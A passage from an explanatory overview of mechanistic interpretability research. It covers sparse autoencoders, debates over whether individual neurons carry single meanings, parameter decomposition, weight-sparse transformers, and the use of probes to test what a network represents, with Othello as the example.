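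### Problems with learned dictionaries

The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions for cat, car and tree, and λ is 0.2. For the cat picture, a strength of 1 gives a perfect reconstruction, and the objective is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. A strength of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Training therefore moves the strength toward 0.9, even though 1 is correct. Some versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths. They still leave an error, because a few items cannot rebuild everything in a real activation. An explanation in terms of the items leaves out whatever the error contains, and the model may use it.

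The penalty can also change what the items mean. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "cat" as two perpendicular directions and uses both when the text mentions a cat. A dictionary with an item for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the cat item instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Because this penalty is lower, training pushes the dictionary toward the second arrangement. The item labelled "animal" is then active for dogs and horses but not for cats. Researchers call this feature absorption. It can mislead someone who ablates the "animal" item and sees no effect on sentences about cats. They might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that cats are animals.

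Feature splitting has a similar cause. With a small dictionary, one item may cover all animals, while a larger dictionary may have separate items for cats, dogs and horses. The number of features researchers find therefore depends partly on the dictionary size they choose.

Dictionaries also vary from one attempt to the next. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that the items are not unique even if the reconstruction is perfect and the number of active items is fixed. For example, if a model's activations are spread over a whole plane, four items that point up, down, left and right can rebuild any of them exactly, using at most two at a time. The same four items turned by 30° can do this too, and the objective gives no reason to treat either set as the model's true features. Training starts from random values, so two runs can end with different dictionaries. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help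 Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 overview, describes how different teams mapped the same model and reported different results. Some features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. One that researchers had labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

The most worrying result is that sparse autoencoders also find features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores often fail to separate these features from ones that training produced. One possible reason is that text already contains many features that rarely occur together, and a random network preserves this structure. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a sensible label doesn't show that a particular feature is one of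 them, just as the outline of a bird in a saliency map may come only from the photograph and not from anything the network learned.

### Cammarata's V-shape

Neurons at least have the advantage that the network computes with them. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so describing a computation takes no more neurons than features. In October, Cammarata went further and argued that the evidence for superposition had been misread.

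He began with the cat-and-car neuron. After years of seeing the images that activate it most, he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. It appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. These cases are the best evidence for the new reading, because a neuron that detected only cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a pool table. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

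*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed its output into several dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car feature in unrelated neurons and later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new one. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but they did not mix unrelated things. This is stronger evidence against superposition than the reinterpretation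 of a single neuron, because superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. These results come from image classifiers and don't settle what happens in language models.

For those, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In this kind of model, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different meanings, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

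A neuron with "one main job" can still respond to quite varied text. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In other cases the inputs only look unrelated. A neuron in another language model was active mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

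### Testing descriptions by prediction

An imaginative enough researcher might find a common theme in any set of texts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to replace such judgements with experiments. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to a few of them.

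Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's job more by what it does in the network than by the topic of the texts that activate it. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar connections and called each group a mode. Activations on texts about different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

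To check which activations matter, they also set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts to zero for each piece of text, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the highest or lowest 3% of its values.

Next, AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

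- **Detection.** Another model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token. The researchers removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and put the simulated activations in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that they considered it possible to repair.
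- **Writing.** A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easier to pass, because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado or any other given subject. A description could also pass by listing two unrelated subjects, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning. Simulation is a harder test because it measures how well the description can replace the neuron inside the model. In that test, over a quarter of the repairable damage remained. Both tests can show that a description is wrong, which makes them better than accepting a label because it looks right to a researcher.

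### What a neuron adds

The cat-and-car neuron became famous for what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, looked instead at what neurons output. Every MLP neuron has a fixed list of output weights. When the neuron is active, it multiplies these weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Many different inputs may activate it, but what it adds can vary only in size and sign.

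To read these lists, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, a technique previously described on the Transformer Circuits Thread. It finds a direction inside the network for each token in the vocabulary, which lets researchers translate a neuron's output into words. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function when judged by its output, even though the two subjects look unrelated and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

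By this standard, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to check their interpretations.

Earlier work suggested that the same concept may have different directions in different layers. If so, a description of a neuron or feature in layer 10 would not help us understand one in layer 20. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

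In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons by their inputs and outputs, and these generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' outputs to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The steering result bears on whether neurons are real parts, because a label for something the network did not use would give no control over its behaviour.

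### Whether "one job" is too loose

The three studies are often quoted together, but their figures answer different questions.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as one job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main theme in the texts that activate the neuron, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One group of similar connections to other neurons, or one such group with nearly all the effect | A majority |
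| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of a neuron adding to the residual stream | No two unrelated concepts added at once | About 99% or more |

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic to him. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

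The neuron for "do it yourself" shows why. Each step in its growth is reasonable, but a long enough chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything. A similar case is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" found in a human brain. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), it also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*, and so represents more than one concept. Cammarata could count it as a neuron with one main job and a related offshoot. He argues, in a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, that when a neuron has two or three meanings, researchers should regard them as a group because the network treats them as similar.

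Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote to his estimate that the share of neurons with one job depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count together. He doesn't think this matters much and cares more about why different things activate the same neuron. If they share it because they are related, a researcher can study the neuron directly, but if the network packed them together arbitrarily, knowing one of the neuron's meanings doesn't help explain the others, so the researcher has to separate them first. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

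The answer counts against the superposition hypothesis, which is about unrelated features, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use neurons in an explanation. If a neuron responds to three related things and later layers treat them differently, a single label will lead to wrong predictions. Tigges and colleagues' modes handle this better, because two uses of a neuron count as different when its connections to the rest of the network differ between them, whether or not a person finds the uses similar.

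A second dispute is whether the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares like with like. *I Can See Everything* warns that it does not, because the 2023 figure came from an automatic procedure applied to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, while the new one came from audits of a different model by a different standard. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a closer comparison. Cammarata used current AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. Chance could shift that figure by about 4 percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from the definition of "one main meaning". Much of the improvement since 2023 seems to be due to better tools and a more generous standard, although Cammarata also expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

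### Weak activations, larger models and unusual text

All three studies could miss meanings that appear only when a neuron is weakly active. This has happened before with SoLU, a rule for neurons that Anthropic researchers designed to discourage superposition. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the change made the model perform worse until they added a normalisation step. They later came to believe that this step helped partly because it let superposition back in through the smaller activations. Tigges and colleagues' ablation partly addresses the concern, since removing the weak activations had little effect. But an average over many texts could hide a large effect on a few.

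inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a little-known group, repeated the ablation on 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model has to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families where the group compared models of ordinary design. Sparse in proportion therefore doesn't mean few. A person could not read descriptions of 286,000 activations to understand one predicted token, though a single behaviour may need far fewer, like the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for making verbs agree with their subjects.

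The group also looked at the model that Goodfire had studied. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which every token passes through, out of their ablation. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%, so the model is still fairly sparse. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the experts' neurons. The group has not yet tested whether this is true of Goodfire's model, and plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

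The choice of text matters here too, as it did for the loop neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work but asked which documents its results came from. The post's author suggests checking whether neuron descriptions still hold in unfamiliar situations, such as gibberish, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. Until someone does this, the 95% detection score is evidence about neurons only on text like that in Goodfire's tests.

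According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might play a quite different role when another neuron is also active. Tigges and colleagues' method would reveal such a combination if it occurred in the texts they studied, but not if it occurs only on rare inputs.

### Where superposition might remain

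Theoretical results suggest that training often produces specialised neurons. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict numbers from inputs that fall into clusters. Individual neurons specialised in features that mattered in one region of the inputs, and a substantial fraction were active mainly on a single cluster. They also proved that this specialisation lets a network learn from less data than methods that use one simplified representation for all inputs. These problems are far simpler than predicting text, but the result offers a reason why training might favour specialised neurons even when networks aren't trained to be readable.

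Even if a network's neurons don't use superposition, other parts of the network could. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are near full capacity. The residual stream needs it more because it has to hold the output of every layer in fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons. Linsefors argues that if the neurons also used superposition, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

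If Linsefors is right, researchers can describe MLP neurons one at a time, but they still need a method such as sparse autoencoders to find the features in the residual stream between MLP layers. Linsefors's last reason is that a method that splits a network's weights into separate working pieces finds fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons, so the pieces would not have to share neurons.

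## Finding the parts in the weights

Linsefors's argument about neurons draws on parameter decomposition, a family of methods that look for a network's parts in its weights. Neurons and sparse autoencoder features describe activations, but the weights determine what the network computes, so the developers of parameter decomposition expect to find the mechanisms in the weights.

### Activations or weights

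Researchers at Goodfire compare activations to a model's thoughts, and note that reading those thoughts doesn't show how the model arrived at them. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, add that studying activations on their own may turn up patterns the network never uses. If red cars are common in the training images, for example, a sparse autoencoder may learn a feature for "red car". The feature helps rebuild the activations, but if later layers use redness and cars separately, the network doesn't use the combined feature. In the comments on the post, Chughtai and Bushnaq conceded that this argument isn't conclusive.

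Transcoders raise a similar worry. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce a layer's output while using only a few features at a time. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that it may compute that output by a different mechanism from the layer it replaces.

One objection is that weights mean little without the inputs they act on. Suppose a network sorts items into A and B. Someone who knows every weight still can't judge whether the network is safe without knowing what A and B are. The size of a weight can also mislead, because superposition creates connections that are only side effects, like the one through which a car lowers the sum for "cat". These connections can't be identified from the weights alone. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, examines them in a trained model.

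Parameter decomposition is partly consistent with this reply. It looks for the parts in the weights but uses the inputs to determine the boundaries between them.

### Splitting a matrix into pieces

The method writes a network's weights as a sum of pieces. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
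2. The network needs only a few of the pieces for any one input.
3. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Lee Sharkey, one of the developers, describes this as "unmerging" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. The idea is to treat the network as if someone had built many small networks and added their weights together, leaving researchers to recover the originals.

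A matrix with four weights is enough to see how the requirements work. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one for cats and one for cars, and two outputs. The first output is 2 × cat + 1 × car, and the second is 1 × cat + 3 × car. With a semicolon between the rows, the matrix is [2 1; 1 3], and it splits like this:

[2 1; 1 3] = [2 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3]

For a picture of a cat, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the whole matrix outputs 2 and 1. The first piece alone gives the same output, while the second piece outputs 0 and 0. For a picture of a car, only the second piece contributes to the output. Each piece is also simple, because it reads one thing from the input and adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to the output. Such a matrix has rank one.

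Other splits fail a requirement. If we divide the matrix by outputs, as [2 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 3], the network needs both pieces for every picture. If we leave the matrix whole, the network needs only one piece for each picture, but that piece does everything the layer does.

Now suppose an earlier layer represents a cat by the inputs 1 and 1, and a car by 1 and −1. The weights are the same, but with the first split both pieces are at work on every picture. The right split is now

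[2 1; 1 3] = [1.5 1.5; 2 2] + [0.5 −0.5; −1 1]

Only the first piece produces output for a cat (3 and 4), and only the second does for a car (1 and −2). We therefore can't identify the pieces from the weights alone. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes this point about matrices in general.

Later versions of the method add a stricter condition. Researchers must be able to remove the pieces the network doesn't need for a given input, in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Suppose the list of pieces also includes [5 0; 0 0] and [−5 0; 0 0]. These cancel, so removing both doesn't change the output for a picture of a cat, and both seem unneeded. But removing only one changes the first output by 5. Without the stricter condition, a method could create a separate piece for each training example and switch on only the matching one. The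 result would be a lookup table that reproduces the network's outputs but reveals nothing about its mechanism.

### Toy networks with known parts

Nobody knows the right pieces of a real network in advance, so Braun and colleagues began with small networks where they could work them out. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with random pieces. For each input, it uses gradients to score every piece, runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. It also trains the pieces to add up to the original weights and to stay simple.

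One of the toy networks stored five features in two activations. Its first matrix had one column for each feature, so it should split into five pieces, one per column. Standard methods for splitting a matrix could find at most two pieces, because the matrix had only two rows. Braun and colleagues' method found all five. The pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions, but were about 11% too short.

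A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that computed 100 functions, one for each of its inputs. Each function doubled its input if it was positive and left it unchanged if it was negative. Since there were more functions than neurons, the network had to spread each function over several neurons. The method found a piece for each function, even when Braun and colleagues divided the neurons between two layers. To test the pieces, they removed half of them at random. The output barely changed if they kept the piece for the active input, but changed a lot if they removed it. Some pieces also computed part of a second function.

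The earlier method was impractical for larger networks because every piece had as many numbers as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess how many pieces each input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed both. Each piece is now a rank-one part of a single matrix, which takes far fewer numbers to store. The new method replaces gradient scores with small networks that learn to predict how important each piece is for each input, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while a piece with importance 0.3 may shrink to as little as 30% of its size. The output must stay the same whatever random numbers are drawn, and a penalty keeps the importance scores low.

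This version recovered the directions and lengths almost perfectly on the network with five features. It also worked on a network with its neurons spread over three layers, where the earlier method had failed.

The two methods gave different results for the network with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues had split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into 100 pieces, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 rank-one pieces that always work together, which makes the whole matrix a single part. They attribute the earlier result to a poor guess about the number of active pieces. They say they did not know beforehand which answer was right, so for this matrix the toy network did not test the methods against a known answer. The case for the newer result is that it reproduces the network's computation more cleanly.

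### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split all 24 matrices in its layers but left out the embedding and unembedding, which hold more than half of the weights. Random removal had left too many combinations untested, so they added an adversary that searches for the partial removals that damage the output most.

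The method produced about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token. Many have a recognisable job. For example, one is active on forms of "to be" and another on newlines. The number in use stayed nearly the same when the researchers allowed eight times as many pieces, whereas the number of items in a transcoder rose roughly in step with the size of its dictionary. This is evidence that the method doesn't split features arbitrarily.

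The pieces also span separate components of the architecture. Language models often have an attention head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, one pair of pieces produces that behaviour in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

The pieces reproduce the model only roughly. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces in place and 2.94 with only those rated important for each token, which is about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. The adversary changed the predictions far more. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320, where 0 means identical predictions. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think perfect robustness is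 too strict a requirement, because an adversary can also exploit random noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The choice of test affects how complicated a behaviour appears. After "< u , v" the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. The model needed only 14 pieces to make this prediction when the others were scaled down in one fixed way. Those 14 failed completely against the adversary, and a set that withstood it had 158 pieces. *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says this casts doubt on many of the subnetworks that other methods have found.

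They also edited the model by hand using one piece, which is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced the pattern it writes with the direction for the letter "o", which made the model predict surprised faces. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a task that suited their method. But the edit shows that they understood what the piece reads and writes well enough to predict the effect of changing it.

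### Training a network with few connections

Another option is to train a network whose parts are already separate. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

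The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same loss.

In one task, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, such as neurons and the single numbers that layers read or write. An early MLP layer has one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that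 value determines the prediction.

Another circuit predicts whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. It did, and long lists also caused this mistake in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had seen is better evidence for the explanation than a tidy diagram.

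The circuits may still misrepresent the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a critique on LessWrong, reports that the search can find a circuit that does well on a nonsensical task, that nodes in a circuit can play roles they don't have in the full model, and that circuits can behave differently from the model on slightly unusual inputs. Earlier work on image tasks found that similar searches can succeed even in a network with random weights. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test.

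In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%.

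Rules for when a weight matters held reliably on new text for 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. This supports the case for sparse training. But most non-zero weights in the sparse model have no reliable rule, and a rule about when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does.

### Full-size models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Larger sparse models were more capable and had smaller circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to compete with the most capable models.

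They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations in both directions. In the sparse model they found the number that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability for a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers. The experiments show that the two models share some information, but they don't show that the models process it by the same steps.

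Parameter decomposition starts from a model that is already trained, so it doesn't sacrifice ability. In May 2026 its developers thought it was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", as quoted in the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Cao and colleagues then tested the adversarial version of the method on single matrices from two much larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 20% of the time for pieces from Google's Gemma-2-2B and 22% for pieces from Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. These results don't settle whether the method works at scale, because the developers had split all the layers of their model together rather than one matrix alone.

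Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% and 57%. It ties each piece to a feature in the residual stream and switches the piece on only when that feature is active. In Qwen's matrix, removing the pieces that most affected a chosen feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random pieces.

These gains came with a weaker guarantee. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that these gave mixed or worse results. Their pieces only have to reproduce the matrix's output on the activations it receives, so Olah's worry that a replacement may work differently from the original applies again. A transcoder, which they treat as a special case of parameter decomposition, scored 60% on Qwen, so on this test there is little distinction between studying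 activations and studying weights.

The largest network Cao and colleagues split in full was GPT-2 small, with 442,368 pieces in 72 matrices. In Gemma and Qwen they split only one matrix each, which is too little to follow a computation from input to output. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute on large models by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as those where a model deceives or refuses, but they have not yet shown that this works.

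## When a network can be said to contain a piece of knowledge

Researchers label the parts they find in a network with subjects such as "French" or "the name of a city", and may then say that the network knows which texts are in French. This can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It can mean that someone could read the information out of the network's activations, or that the network uses the information to produce its output. The strongest claim is that the network holds a representation of the property, which can be wrong about a particular text.

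### Information, use and misrepresentation

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, in an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026). A person can count the rings to learn how old the tree is, but no part of the tree uses them for this purpose. If a drought leaves a tree without a ring for one year, a forester may get its age wrong, but the tree has made no error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws the same distinction between information, which is always true, and representation, which may be false. A rock lying in the sun and a thermometer both give information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it and can therefore show it wrongly.

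In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria for deciding when activations in a language model represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate them for a pattern of activations h and a property Z of the input, such as being in French:

- Information: h correlates with Z closely enough that someone could train a classifier to predict Z from h.
- Use: the network relies on this information for its task, so removing it from h makes the network do worse.
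- Misrepresentation: copying the pattern from an input that has Z into the run on an input that lacks it makes the network more likely to treat the second input as if it had Z.

The information criterion can be stated exactly using the mutual information I(h; Z), which is the amount, in bits, by which seeing h reduces uncertainty about Z. If half of the texts are French, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If a classifier that reads h is then right 90% of the time, I(h; Z) is at least 0.53 bits.

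Adding a neuron C to the two-neuron distance network gives a case that meets only this criterion, if C sums the two inputs and has an output weight of 0. C's activation is 8 for the inputs 5 and 3, and 10 for 3 and 7. The activation gives the exact sum, but removing C or forcing its activation from 8 to 10 doesn't change the network's output. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", makes the same point about brains. If no other part of the system receives the information in one area, that information plays no role in the animal's behaviour or in any explanation of it.

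Philosophers disagree about whether the misrepresentation criterion is necessary. Harding defends it because representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representations can leave misrepresentation out. The criterion is still useful in experiments on networks. A network may do worse after a removal simply because its activations are now unlike any that occurred in training. If copying in the "French" pattern makes a network continue an English text in French, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

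### What a probe shows

The usual tool for the information criterion is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. Researchers run the network on thousands of inputs, save the activations at one place, label each input with the property, and train the probe on these pairs. They then test it on new inputs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has its own layer of neurons.

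A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A probe on neuron C would predict the sum of the inputs perfectly. The probe may also have learned something that is correlated with the property. If all the French texts in its training set came from newspapers, it may detect newspaper style instead of French.

Another worry is that a nonlinear probe might compute Z itself. The early layers may keep nearly all the information about Z that the input contains, so a powerful enough probe could work out from them almost anything that one can work out from the text. A linear probe is more informative because the neurons in the next layer also compute weighted sums of what they receive. They could therefore use whatever the probe finds, though they may not.

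A probe's accuracy also means little without a baseline, as *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues. The paper proposes measuring the accuracy one could reach from simpler information, then calculating how much of the gap between that and a perfect score the probe closes.

### The network that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied these ideas to the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares where players put their discs, such as D3 or C5, and included neither the board nor the rules.

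On new games, the move the network ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained the network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves and tested it on sequences it had never seen, and it still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves and the rules together determine the position, so the transcript already contains all the information about the board. To find out whether the network computes the position, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is right 53% of the time. A linear probe on the untrained network was right about 73% of the time, because even random weights preserve some information about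 the moves. The untrained network could hardly make a legal move, so it contained this information without using it.

On the trained network, the best linear probe was right only about 80% of the time, but a nonlinear probe reached 98%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, computed the board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt by having the probe predict instead whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

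| Method of predicting each square | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Most common state of that square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so it makes sense for it to record whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This explains why the linear probe for colour did badly. If +1 stands for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and +1 stands for black to move and −1 for white, then the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers (+1 for black, −1 for white), and no weighted sum of them equals that product.

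*How High Is 0.6?* later compared the probes with a baseline, the score for predicting the board as if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for black and white scored below this baseline, so the placement of the discs alone accounts for its accuracy. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

### Changing the board inside the network

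None of these probes shows that the network uses its representation of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a thought experiment about this problem. Suppose a crow outside a window hears two people playing Othello and begins to call out legal moves. The players then find two kinds of seeds on the windowsill, arranged like the pieces in their game. The arrangement suggests that the crow is keeping track of the board. To check, the players could swap one seed and see whether the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

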